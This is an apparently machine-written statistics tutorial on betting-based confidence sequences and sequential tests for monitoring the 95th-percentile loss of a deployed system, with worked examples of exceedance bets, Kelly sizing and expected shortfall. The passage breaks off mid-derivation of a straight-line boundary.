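# Anytime-valid confidence sequences for monitoring the loss quantiles of a deployed system

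## Loss quantiles, repeated checks and why ordinary intervals fail

A confidence sequence for a loss quantile is a running statistical interval around a high percentile of a deployed system's losses. A *loss* scores how bad one output or case was, with higher numbers meaning worse. Examples are a forecast's error, the seconds a user waited, and a reviewer's severity mark. Losses arrive one at a time, and the operator wants to check them every day, or after every case, and act when the bad cases get worse. Textbook intervals assume a single analysis at a sample size chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence doesn't need that assumption, because all of its intervals contain the true percentile with a probability that the operator sets. The operator can therefore check as often as they like and stop for any reason.

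### Losses, quantiles and exceedances

Take twenty cases in which the loss is the number of minutes that staff spent putting the system's output right. In order of size they are

0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9, 12, 40.

The *distribution function* F(v) is the probability that a loss is at most v. Fifteen of the twenty losses are 5 minutes or less, so F(5) for the list is 0.75. The *p-quantile* Q(p) is the smallest value v for which F(v) is at least p. Nineteen of the twenty losses are at most 12 minutes, so the list's 0.95-quantile, or 95th percentile, is 12 minutes. This is only an estimate of the quantile the operator cares about, which is the 0.95-quantile of the distribution that produced the list.

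The *loss limit* c is the highest 0.95-quantile an operator will tolerate, and any loss above c is an *exceedance*. Q(0.95) is at most c exactly when the exceedance rate is at most 5%. With c at 15 minutes, one of the twenty losses in the list is an exceedance, a rate of 5%, so the limit is met. With c at 10 minutes, two are exceedances, a rate of 10%, so the limit is not met, which agrees with the 0.95-quantile of 12 minutes. Quantile monitoring uses this equivalence throughout to turn a question about a percentile into a question about how often a yes-or-no event happens.

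A gap in the data can leave more than one candidate for the quantile. Here, any value from 12 up to 40 splits the list nineteen to one. Howard and Ramdas (2021), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, therefore distinguish a lower quantile (here 12, the definition above) from an upper one (here 40). The two are equal when F is continuous and strictly increasing around the quantile.

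A high quantile can reveal long delays that the mean hides. The list has a mean of 5.5 minutes and a 0.95-quantile of 12, while ten cases of 5 minutes and ten of 6 have the same mean but a 0.95-quantile of 6. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe this problem at Netflix, where a new software release can leave the average delay before a film starts unchanged and still lengthen the longest delays. The company's engineers treat that as a severe fault, on the grounds that an extra second does more harm to a viewer whose waits are already long. Monitoring the mean also requires a stronger assumption. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, monitor average losses and have to assume that the loss is bounded, since otherwise a rare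 enormous value could put the true mean far from anything in the sample. A quantile depends only on how many losses fall on each side of a value, so no bound is necessary. For the same reason, a quantile can miss an increase in the largest losses, so the mean should be monitored too. If the worst case in the list had taken 400 minutes, the 0.95-quantile would still be 12, but the mean would have risen from 5.5 to 23.5.

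### What repeated checks do to an ordinary interval

We assume for now that the losses are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the sample size is fixed at 1,000. The share of losses at or below the true Q(0.95) will be close to 0.95, with a standard deviation of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.007. The interval from the sample's 93.6th percentile to its 96.4th therefore contains Q(0.95) in about 95% of samples. This is an ordinary 95% confidence interval, and its guarantee holds only for a single check at a sample size chosen before the data came in.

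An operator who recomputes the interval after every loss, and raises an alarm the first time the whole interval lies above c, uses it differently. One bad interval anywhere in the series is enough for a false alarm. Ten looks at ten separate samples, each with a 5% chance of error, would go wrong at least once about 40% of the time. Looks at accumulating data overlap, so the errors pile up more slowly, but they do pile up. A table in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives the true false-alarm rates for a tester who applies a nominal 5% test at every look:

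| Looks at the data | Normal data | Binomial data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

Binomial data, like exceedances, are counts of yes-or-no outcomes. Their error rates climb later because counts are whole numbers, so a nominal 5% test on a small count often has a true error rate well under 5%. The rates in both columns are still rising at the hundredth look.

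In the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, Gluud and Thorlund (2025) trace the study of repeated checks from Peter Armitage's work to a two-page note that McPherson wrote for doctors in 1974. McPherson showed that ten unadjusted looks at the data raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. He also insisted that the trial's protocol should state the number and timing of the looks. A clinical trial can do this, but the number of looks can't be fixed in advance for a system that stays in use indefinitely.

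Podkopaev and Ramdas ran the corresponding experiment for model monitoring. They drew yes-or-no outcomes with a true rate of 0.6 and used the usual normal approximation to compute a lower bound that should exceed the true rate at most 10% of the time. The bound met that limit at any single sample size. They then recomputed it as data accumulated in 1,000 sequences of 1,000 outcomes each, and tracked the share of sequences in which it had exceeded the true rate at least once. That share quickly passed 10%. A lower bound built from a betting argument, of the kind described below, stayed within 10% in both tests.

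Lindon and colleagues ran a longer simulation, with worse results. They generated two streams of data from the same distribution, so every alarm was false. After each new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per stream, they applied two standard tests for a difference at the 5% level. In 100 runs, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave 64 false alarms and the Mann–Whitney test gave 57. Their sequential test gave none on the same data. That result slightly overstates the sequential test's advantage, because a test that must keep its total error under 5% over an unlimited future uses little of that allowance in the first 5,000 observations. The same caution delays its response to real differences.

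A simple fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowance α among the looks so that their separate chances of error add up to α. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this with a look after every 25 outcomes. When look i gets α/2^i, the bound stops tightening because the confidence required at each look rises fast enough to cancel the gain from new data. Shares proportional to 1/i² work better, but the resulting bound was still looser than the betting bound at every sample size in the experiment. Both divisions ignore the overlap between looks, so they allow for far more error than actually occurs.

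Simulations cover only a finite number of checks, and ordinary intervals do even worse when checking never ends. The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far a running average strays from its true value as observations accumulate without end. In units of its standard deviation at time t, the largest deviations grow like √(2 log log t), where t is the number of observations. This growth is very slow, from about 1.97 at a thousand observations to 2.29 at a million, but it has no upper limit, so the average eventually strays beyond the 1.96 standard deviations that an ordinary 95% interval allows however many observations there are.

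Howard and Ramdas give the version for quantiles. Suppose the interval at time t ends at the sample's (p + u(t))-quantile, where u(t) is the margin on the probability scale. If the ratio of u(t) to √(2p(1 − p) log log t / t) stays below 1 in the long run, then with probability 1 the true quantile at some time reaches or passes the upper end of the interval. The ordinary interval has u(t) = 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/t), for which the ratio shrinks to zero, so it eventually misses with probability 1. Intervals at 99% or 99.9% also miss eventually, only later. The theorem doesn't give the time of the miss, so the simulated rates are useful too. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) trace this concern to the 1940s, when Feller saw researchers on extra-sensory perception sampling until they had a significant result. In 1954 Anscombe called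 this "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

### Confidence sequences and stopping rules

A *confidence sequence* for Q(p) is a sequence of intervals C(1), C(2), C(3) and so on, one after each loss, such that

P( Q(p) lies in C(t) for every t ≥ 1 ) ≥ 1 − α.

A confidence sequence C(t) covers Q(p) at every t simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α, whereas an ordinary interval guarantees that coverage only at each t taken alone. Suppose an operator raises an alarm when C(t) lies wholly above c. If Q(p) is in fact at most c, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most α, which is called the *false-alarm level*.

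A *stopping rule* tells the operator, at each time and from the data so far, whether to stop or continue. Ramdas (2018) proves in *Confidence sequences*, a set of course notes, that covering the truth at all times is equivalent to covering it at the stopping time under every stopping rule. An operator who acts on the interval only when stopping therefore still needs coverage at all times if the guarantee must hold for every rule. If no interval misses the truth, the one at the stopping time does not either, so coverage at all times implies coverage under every rule. For the converse, consider the rule "stop the first time the interval misses". Under this rule, the chance of stopping on an interval that misses equals the chance that any interval ever misses, so a guarantee for every rule must also hold for all times. The result also extends to an analyst who picks a past moment in hindsight.

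Staying valid under repeated checks makes an interval wider, though less than one might expect. For means, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, computed a sequence that stays within twice the width of the ordinary fixed-sample interval while the sample grows by five orders of magnitude. The increase can be this small because the margin only has to outgrow √(2 log log t), which grows very slowly.

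### The gambler and Ville's inequality

The standard way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against a hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin is fair. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and before every toss stakes a fifth of her current money on heads at even odds, so each toss multiplies her wealth by 1.2 or 0.8. If the coin is fair, her expected wealth after the next toss equals her current wealth. A process with this property is called a *martingale*. If the expected next value is at most the current one, the process is a *supermartingale*. Her wealth over time is called the *wealth process*, and large wealth is evidence against the hypothesis. If the coin actually lands heads 70% of the time, her wealth will grow by about 6% a toss in the long run and will typically reach 20 after about fifty tosses.

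The betting game works for loss quantiles because each loss either falls at or below a candidate value x or doesn't, like a coin flip. If the losses have a continuous distribution, x is a 0.95-quantile exactly when each loss falls at or below x with probability 0.95, so a gambler can test a candidate x by betting against that probability.

Many hypotheses worth testing, such as "Q(0.95) is at most c", hold for a whole family of distributions. To test such a hypothesis, statisticians use an *e-process*, a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, whichever distribution in the family is true. Ramdas and colleagues describe it as the smallest wealth across many games played at once on the same data, one against each distribution in the family. For some very large families, no supermartingale can grow even when the hypothesis is false, yet a useful e-process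 exists.

*Ville's inequality* says how likely a gambler is to get rich when the hypothesis is true. For a nonnegative martingale or supermartingale M(t) that starts at 1,

P( M(t) ≥ 1/α for some t ) ≤ α.

Suppose the gambler quits as soon as her wealth reaches 1/α, or at toss n if that comes first. No quitting rule of this kind makes a fair or unfavourable game profitable, so her expected wealth when she quits is at most 1. She holds at least 1/α in the runs where she reached the target and at least 0 in all others, so her expected wealth is also at least 1/α times the probability of reaching the target by toss n. That probability is therefore at most α. This is true for every n, and so for the unlimited game.

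At α = 0.05 the target is 20. A gambler betting on a fair coin has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20, however long she plays and however she varies her stakes. Markov's inequality gives the same limit for her wealth at a single toss chosen in advance. Ville's inequality gives it for all tosses together, with no correction for repeated checks. The bound is slightly loose in practice, because wealth that moves in jumps usually lands somewhat past 20. An e-process satisfies Ville's inequality under every distribution in its family.

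The operator raises an alarm the first time the wealth reaches 1/α, which keeps the false-alarm probability over the whole life of the system at or below α. The alarm stands even if the wealth later falls, because Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α. To build a confidence sequence, the operator imagines a separate gambler betting against each candidate value of the quantile and keeps, at each time, the values whose gamblers' wealth has not yet reached 1/α. The wealth of the gambler betting against the true value ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so the true value stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − α.

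### From Ville to the present revival

Jean Ville published the inequality in 1939 as a theorem on gamblers' ruin. In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed sequential tests, which let an analyst check the data after each observation under a stopping rule set in advance. The habit of fixing the sample first was still strong in 1952, when Robbins wrote in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* that statistical theory had until recently been restricted to samples whose size and composition were settled before the experiment began.

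Robbins returned to the subject with Donald Darling, and in 1967 they published a confidence sequence for the median. Howard and Ramdas also credit them with the idea of a confidence sequence, but Paulson (1969), in *Sequential Interval Estimation for the Means of Normal Populations*, finds such sequences already in a chapter of Wald's, and had used them himself before Darling and Robbins did. The work on quantiles, though, starts with the 1967 paper. Its method extends directly from the median to any other quantile, but it uses the same margin for all of them, which is a drawback for monitoring. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the median and 0.0475 at p = 0.95, a margin sized for the median is more than twice what the 95th percentile requires.

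According to Ramdas and colleagues, these ideas remained a niche topic in statistics until about 2017. By then, companies running online experiments had begun to monitor their results continuously with methods meant for a single look, and machine-learning researchers needed intervals that stay valid while an algorithm decides what to sample next. The paper by Howard and colleagues, first posted in 2018, gave general methods for constructing such intervals without knowing the distribution of the data. The intervals are still getting narrower. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, derive a confidence sequence for the average of bounded observations whose mean may change over time. In their experiments, it was the tightest closed-form sequence they could find at sample sizes up to about a million.

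## Testing a loss limit by betting on exceedances

The betting method from the coin-tossing game can test a loss limit. Before the first monitored loss, the operator must choose what counts as one observation, the quantile level p, the limit c, and which claim the data should support. If the operator picks c after looking at the losses, the hypothesis depends on the data used to test it, and the false-alarm guarantee no longer holds.

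### Choices before the first loss

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assess AI agents for professional work. They treat one whole task, such as a single audit question about one patient's record, as the unit of observation, and define success for each kind of work in writing beforehand. They use one set of cases to decide how much human review an agent needs, then freeze that policy and test it on cases that played no part in the decision. An operator can likewise derive the loss limit c from old losses, or from what users will tolerate, and then start the wealth at 1 with the next loss.

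The unit of observation matters because the gambler bets on each loss knowing the ones before it. Suppose an assistant writes five replies in every conversation, and in one conversation out of twenty all five are bad. Only 5% of replies exceed the limit, so the 95th percentile is acceptable, but once the first reply is bad, the other four are certain to be bad too. A gambler who doubles her money on each exceedance turns 1 unit into 32 in one bad conversation, and the monitor raises a false alarm. If the operator scores each conversation once, by its worst reply, the exceedance rate is still 5% and this problem disappears, provided that the conversations don't influence one another.

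An *alarm* is a finding that Q(0.95) is above c, and a *clearance* is a finding that it is at most c. They need separate bets, and the absence of one is not evidence for the other. If there is no alarm after thirty losses, that is mostly because thirty losses are too few. A team running a deployed system will usually care more about the alarm, while a team seeking permission to extend the system to more users needs the clearance.

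### The wealth process for a loss limit

Let Y(t) be 1 if loss number t is above c and 0 otherwise. If Q(0.95) is at most c, each Y(t) is the flip of a coin that comes up 1 with probability at most 0.05. The gambler starts with W(0) = 1, and her wealth changes by

W(t) = W(t − 1) × (1 + λ(t) × (Y(t) − (1 − p))).

She picks the bet λ(t) before she sees loss t. It must lie between 0 and 1/(1 − p), which is 20 here, because a larger bet could leave her with negative wealth.

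Her bet is equivalent to buying tickets that cost 1 unit each and pay 20 if the next loss is an exceedance and nothing otherwise. The price is fair if the exceedance rate is 5%. A bet of λ spends the fraction 0.05λ of her wealth on tickets and keeps the rest, so λ = 20 spends everything. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, discuss tests of this type for the risk figures that banks report to regulators. A bank that reports a higher figure has to hold more capital but is less likely to fail the test.

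Let q be the probability that loss t exceeds the limit, given everything the gambler knew when she bet. Her expected wealth after the loss is W(t − 1) × (1 + λ(t)(q − 0.05)). If q is at most 0.05 and λ(t) is not negative, this is at most W(t − 1), so her wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, if the alarm is raised when W(t) reaches 20, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

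The argument does not depend on how good the bets are. Chen and Weng (2026) use this in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* to test robots, sizing the bets with a collection of simulators. Their proof of validity holds however accurate the simulators are, and even without them. The simulators affect only how quickly the wealth grows. Bets may depend on past losses and on outside guesses about the overall rate, but not on features of the case being bet on, unless the operator wants the limit to hold separately for every type of case. If the gambler looks at the next case and bets more because it seems hard, q becomes the exceedance rate among hard cases, which can be above 5% while the overall rate is below it. She would then make money against a system that meets its limit.

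Negative bets are also ruled out, because they make money when exceedances are rarer than 5%. A gambler who used them would raise alarms about a system that was performing better than required.

Because only Y(t) enters the formula, the losses needn't be numbers. Howard and Ramdas prove their quantile results for any fully ordered set of outcomes, and the betting test also works for a scale such as minor, serious, critical, with c set at "serious". Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) prove in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* that every test martingale for the mean of observations between 0 and 1 is the wealth from some sequence of bets of this form, so restricting the gambler to such bets excludes no test martingale and leaves only λ to design.

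### How large a bet, and how long until the alarm

Suppose that 10% of losses in fact exceed c, twice what the limit allows. With a constant bet λ, the logarithm of the wealth is a sum of independent terms, so after many losses it is close to t times the average term,

g(λ) = 0.1 × ln(1 + 0.95λ) + 0.9 × ln(1 − 0.05λ).

The function g is the growth rate, and the bet that maximises it is often called the *Kelly bet*, after John Kelly, who connected the growth of a gambler's wealth with information theory in 1956. For a true exceedance rate θ the Kelly bet is (θ − 0.05)/(0.05 × 0.95), or about 1.05 when θ is 0.10. That bet multiplies wealth by 2 on an exceedance and by 0.947 on any other loss. In general the two factors are θ/0.05 and (1 − θ)/0.95. Each is the probability of the outcome at the suspected rate divided by its probability at the tolerated rate. Ramdas and colleagues note that such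 a likelihood ratio is the growth-optimal bet whenever one fully specified distribution is tested against another, and a gambler who repeats it on every loss is carrying out Wald's sequential test.

At the Kelly bet, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.0541, or about 0.0207, per loss. Reaching a wealth of 20, whose logarithm is 3.00, therefore takes about 3.00/0.0207, or 145, losses.

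With c at 10 minutes, two of the twenty correction times listed earlier are exceedances. As an example path, suppose the 12-minute case arrives seventh and the 40-minute case sixteenth, and each later group of twenty cases repeats the pattern.

| Cases so far | Exceedances so far | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.45 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 2 | 1.88 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.51 |
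| 100 | 10 | 7.89 |
| 127 | 13 | 17.24 |
| 135 | 13 | 11.19 |
| 136 | 14 | 22.37 |

The alarm comes at case 136. Until then, the wealth falls by about 5% on every ordinary case and rises on each exceedance. The operator can also report the strength of the evidence before any alarm. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024), which bets on a stream of zeros and ones in the same way, turns the wealth into a p-value valid at any stopping time. One such p-value is 1 divided by the highest wealth so far. After case 127 it is 1/17.24, or 0.058.

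Real streams are less regular, so 145 losses is a first approximation. An alarm can only come on an exceedance, which doubles the wealth, so the wealth at the alarm is between 20 and 40. The average alarm time is therefore between 145 and 179 losses. The alarm time varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of roughly 130 losses. Because the wealth can overshoot 20, the probability of a false alarm is between 2.5% and 5% when the true exceedance rate is exactly 5%.

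Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026), in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, suggest avoiding the overshoot by capping the payoff at what the gambler needs to reach the threshold, since money beyond it has no use. If her wealth is 15, an exceedance needs to multiply it by only 1.33 to reach 20. A bet of 0.35 does this, and a loss within the limit then reduces her wealth by 1.8% instead of 5.3%.

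Changing the size of the bet has uneven effects. The next table keeps the true rate at 10%.

| Factor on an exceedance | Factor otherwise | Growth per loss | Approximate losses to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.974 | 0.0165 | 181 |
| 2 | 0.947 | 0.0207 | 145 |
| 3 | 0.895 | 0.0098 | 307 |
| 4 | 0.842 | −0.0160 | may never come |

Betting half the Kelly bet lengthens the wait for an alarm by 36 losses, and betting twice the Kelly bet more than doubles it. With a bet above about 2.6, the wealth shrinks in the long run even though the limit is broken. At λ = 20, the test raises an alarm if the first loss is an exceedance and otherwise never does. Its false-alarm rate is 5%, as required, but it detects the system with a 10% exceedance rate one time in ten.

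With the right bet for each true rate, the waiting time depends mostly on how far that rate is from 5%:

| True exceedance rate | Finding | Approximate losses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | alarm | 21 |
| 15% | alarm | 43 |
| 10% | alarm | 145 |
| 7% | alarm | 800 |
| 6% | alarm | 3,000 |
| 4% | clearance | 2,700 |
| 3% | clearance | 610 |
| 2% | clearance | 247 |
| 1% | clearance | 121 |

No other valid test can shorten these times by much. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal and Ramdas, 2025) proves that for small α, the number of losses any valid sequential test needs is, to first order, at least ln(1/α) divided by this best growth rate. A stricter α requires only moderately more losses because the number grows with ln(1/α). At a true exceedance rate of 10%, α = 0.01 needs about 223 losses instead of 145. A higher quantile requires many more. For p = 0.99, a true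 exceedance rate of 2% is again double the tolerated rate, but the alarm takes about 765 losses because exceedances are one-fifth as frequent. An operator with a few hundred cases a month may do better with a strict limit on the 95th percentile than a loose limit on the 99th.

### Clearing a system

To clear the system, the gambler bets against exceedances. Her wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ((1 − p) − Y(t)), where λ now lies between 0 and 1/p, about 1.05. This wealth is also a supermartingale if exceedances occur at a rate of 5% or more. The operator clears the system when the wealth reaches 20.

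If a good system has a true exceedance rate of 2%, the Kelly bet multiplies wealth by 0.98/0.95, or 1.032, on each ordinary loss and by 0.4 on each exceedance. Log wealth then grows by an average of 0.0121 per loss, so clearance takes about 247 losses. With no exceedances it takes 97, and each exceedance adds about thirty.

To clear a system as quickly as possible, the gambler can stake all her wealth on every loss by setting λ = 1/0.95. Each loss within the limit then multiplies her wealth by 1.053, and 59 in a row are enough to clear the system, since 0.95 to the power 59 is just under 0.05. A single exceedance reduces her wealth to zero permanently. The system with a 2% exceedance rate has a chance of 0.98 to the power 59, about 30%, of getting through 59 losses without one. In the other 70% of cases, the data up to the exceedance can no longer help clear the system, and restarting with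 new wealth requires a separate share of α. The smaller bet is nearly always better, unless the operator will have only about sixty losses to work with.

An operator can run the alarm and the clearance side by side, each at α = 0.05, without dividing the error allowance. Only the alarm can be wrong if Q(0.95) is at most c, and only the clearance can be wrong if it is above c, so the total chance of a wrong finding is at most 5%. In a test of one exact value, both bets might wrongly reject that value, so *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) gives half of the error allowance to each side.

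With constant bets nobody has to compute wealth at all. After n losses, the doubling bet has reached 20 if the number of exceedances is at least 4.01 + 0.0724n, and the clearance bet has reached 20 if the number is at most 0.0328n − 3.16. In whole numbers:

| Losses seen | Alarm if exceedances reach | Clear if exceedances are at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0 |
| 250 | 23 | 5 |
| 500 | 41 | 13 |
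| 1,000 | 77 | 29 |

An ordinary 5% test with a single look after 100 losses would require ten exceedances, so in this case checking after every loss requires two more. The table also shows a weakness of constant bets. The two lines never meet, and a system whose true rate lies between about 3.3% and 7.2% may stay between them however many losses arrive.

### Betting when the true rate is unknown

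The doubling bet is right for a true rate of 10%, but the operator doesn't know the true rate. At 7% the limit is still broken, yet the same bet makes the expected logarithm of the wealth fall, while a smaller bet would make it grow. More generally, Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026) prove in *On E-Backtesting* that some stake makes the expected logarithm of the wealth grow whenever a ticket is worth more on average than it costs, and that otherwise the best stake is zero. The difficulty is finding a suitable stake from the same losses that the gambler bets on.

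She can re-estimate the exceedance rate before each bet. One simple version starts from a guess of 10%, weighted as if it came from ten cases, and updates it after each real case. She places the Kelly bet for the current estimate, or no bet when the estimate is 5% or less. In the example path, her wealth after the first six ordinary cases is 0.82, compared with 0.72 under the constant bet. But her estimate has dropped to 6.25% by then, so the exceedance in case seven multiplies her wealth by only 1.25. In a longer stream, the estimate settles near the true rate, and her bet settles near the one she would place if she knew that rate.

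Betting formulas designed for other kinds of data can perform poorly on rare exceedances. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a bet that depends on a running estimate of the variance, starting at 1/4, the largest variance possible for data between 0 and 1. When only a few percent of cases are exceedances, the variance is much lower, around 0.05 to 0.09. The formula's first bet at α = 0.05 is 6.5, and after six cases without an exceedance the wealth has fallen to 0.24. The recommended safety cap, half or three quarters of the largest allowed bet, doesn't prevent this because it is 10 or 15 here, and bets cause problems from 2.6 upward.

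A second common formula errs in the other direction. Chen and Weng describe a baseline that bets half of (m̂ − 0.05)/(v̂ + (m̂ − 0.05)²), where m̂ and v̂ are the running mean and variance. With the true values for a 10% system, the bet is 0.27, about a quarter of the exact Kelly bet, because the formula uses an approximation that suits small, symmetric gains and losses. The alarm would then take about 280 losses. Both formulas preserve the false-alarm guarantee, but they were meant for intervals around a mean, so an operator who copies one from a software package into an exceedance monitor should first simulate the waiting time.

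A *mixture* of bets avoids the need to estimate the true rate. The gambler divides her 1 unit among several accounts and gives each its own constant bet. A sum of supermartingales is a supermartingale, so the threshold of 20 also applies to the total across accounts. Suppose three equal accounts are tuned to true rates of 7%, 10% and 20%. If the true rate is 10%, the middle account starts with a third of a unit and must grow sixtyfold to reach 20 alone, which takes about 198 losses instead of 145. If the true rate is 20%, the alarm comes after about 29 losses, against 21 for someone who knew the rate and about 31 for the doubling bet. If it is 7%, the mixture reaches 20 after about 1,090 losses, whereas the doubling bet might never reach it. The mixture's figures are slightly pessimistic because the other accounts also contribute some money. Splitting the unit three ways reduces her wealth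 by at most a factor of 3 compared with putting everything in the best account, which adds a fixed delay for a given true rate, however long the monitoring goes on.

Ramdas and colleagues describe the continuous version, in which the gambler spreads her money over a range of alternatives according to a weighting function. They stress that the weights only divide her stake and need not express anyone's beliefs. For a one-sided alarm, the weights must be restricted to exceedance rates above 5%. Standard weights over all rates from 0 to 1 include negative bets, with the consequences described above.

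A mixture of four or five bet sizes is a sensible default for most monitors because it doesn't rely on a running estimate, which can be inaccurate in the first few dozen losses. Bets based on a running estimate catch up later, and the operator can add them to the mixture as a separate account.

### Bets tuned to a deadline

The Kelly bet is best for triggering an alarm in the distant future, but an operator who must decide by the end of a trial period cares about the chance of an alarm before then. Suppose the wealth is 4 and one loss remains to be observed. The doubling bet can raise the wealth to at most 8, so it cannot trigger an alarm. A bet that multiplies wealth by 5 on an exceedance can raise it to 20, and if the system's exceedance rate is 10%, it has a 10% chance of triggering the alarm. The larger bet is better here because wealth left over at the deadline has no further use.

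*Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (Taga, Oymak and Shekhar, 2026) studies this choice for data between 0 and 1 and finds that the right bet depends on the time left and the gambler's wealth. A gambler on schedule to reach the threshold by the deadline should stay close to the Kelly bet. One who has fallen behind should bet more, and one who is ahead should bet less to protect her lead. In one example, the hypothesis is that a coin is fair, the true probability of heads is 0.6, and twenty tosses remain. The Kelly bet of 0.4 reaches the threshold by the deadline with probability 0.0009, while a bet of 1.5 does so with probability 0.13.

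The best betting policy depends on the unknown distribution, so researchers trained a neural network on 500,000 simulated tests to choose at each step between half the estimated Kelly bet, the full estimated Kelly bet, and the largest bet allowed. They then ran it without further training on DNA-methylation and humidity measurements, with a deadline of 100 observations. It had the highest chance of rejecting a false hypothesis by the deadline in five of six settings and came very close to the best in the sixth. Versions trained on yes-or-no data, which are closer to exceedances, beat the other methods at true means of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50. The network can't break the false-alarm guarantee because each bet is set before the observation it applies to.

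Clerico and colleagues show that if a test is judged only by its chance of rejecting by a fixed deadline, the optimal test may reject late, because an early alarm counts no more than a late one. For normally distributed data, it never rejects before the last observation and is the same as the ordinary fixed-sample test. For yes-or-no data, it can reject sooner but remains conservative until close to the end. This is a poor property in a monitor, because each day of delay means more bad cases.

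They therefore also let the value of an alarm decay gradually, as e^(−t/T), where a smaller T means faster decay. The approximately best constant bet is then larger than the Kelly bet, and approaches it as T grows. The larger bet tends to raise an alarm sooner, but it is certain to raise one eventually only if T is at least 1 divided by the Kelly growth rate, which in the worked example is 1/0.0207, or about 48 losses. With T set to 30 losses, the monitor would often catch a 10% system quickly but sometimes never catch it.

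### What the exceedance count leaves out

A quantile doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it, so no bet on exceedances will detect that those losses are getting larger. Chatrath and colleagues account for this by allowing an additional limit on tail risk in workflows where the severity of failures matters.

The quantile of a total loss can also exceed the sum of the quantiles of its parts. Suppose two parts of a system each cause a loss of 100 in 4% of cases, independently, and no loss otherwise. Each has a 0.95-quantile of 0. Together they cause a loss of at least 100 in 7.8% of cases, so the 0.95-quantile of the total is 100. Monitored separately, each part would meet any nonnegative limit, but the combined system would fail any limit below 100.

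This defect is well known in finance, where a quantile of losses is called *value-at-risk*. Oestmann and Dickhaus recount that the Basel Committee, which writes the guidelines for bank supervision, has moved from value-at-risk to *expected shortfall*, the average of all quantiles above level p. For continuous losses, this equals the mean of the losses beyond Q(p). The expected shortfall of a sum is never more than the sum of the parts' expected shortfalls. In the example, it is 80 for each part and 103 for the total.

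A gambler can also bet on expected shortfall. If z is the 0.95-quantile and r is the largest expected shortfall the operator will tolerate, the ticket costs 1 and pays (loss − z)/(0.05 × (r − z)) when the loss is above z. With z at 12 minutes and r at 30, the ticket pays about 1.1 for a loss of 13 minutes, 31 for a loss of 40 and 431 for a loss of 400. An exceedance ticket, by contrast, pays 20 for any loss above c.

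This bet needs the value of z, which the operator seldom knows. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) computes the wealth for every candidate value that the model and the data still allow, and takes the smallest. The result is still an e-process, though no longer a supermartingale, so the threshold of 1/α remains valid if one of the candidates is right throughout. Taking the smallest wealth slows the test. Expected shortfall also exists only if the losses have a finite mean, which counting exceedances does not require.

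## Computing a confidence sequence for one quantile

Unlike the betting test, a confidence sequence for Q(0.95) doesn't require the operator to fix a limit c in advance. As long as every interval contains Q(0.95), the system violates any limit below the current interval and meets any limit above it. The operator can therefore choose c after seeing the losses, or change it partway through, and the chance of ever making a wrong finding stays at or below α. But alarms come later than from a bet tuned to a single limit. The methods below assume that the losses are independent draws from one distribution.

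### From candidate values to two sample quantiles

As before, if the losses have a continuous distribution, each one has a 95% chance of falling at or below the true Q(0.95). A sequential test rejects a candidate x when the number of losses at or below x is too far from 0.95t, and the interval at time t consists of the candidates that the test has not rejected. Testing infinitely many candidates requires no correction for multiple testing, because the interval misses the true value only if the test rejects that value.

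The operator needs to run only finitely many tests. The count changes only when x passes an observed loss, so the test accepts or rejects all candidates between two neighbouring losses together. It rejects counts that are too low or too high, so the remaining candidates form a single interval whose endpoints are observed losses. If the test accepts counts from 914 to 986 after 1,000 losses, the interval runs from the 914th smallest loss to the 987th smallest. The accepted counts depend on t, p and α but not on the losses, so the operator can tabulate them before monitoring begins. The remaining task is to find the narrowest range of counts that keeps the total error at α over unlimited time.

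### A straight-line boundary

Howard and Ramdas start with a simple version. Let ξ(i) be 1 if loss i is at or below the true quantile Q(p) and 0 otherwise. Nobody can observe ξ(i), because Q(p) is unknown, but each ξ(i) is 1 with probability p. For a fixed number λ above 0, define

L(t) = exp( λ × [ξ(1) + … + ξ(t) − pt] − λ²t/8 ).

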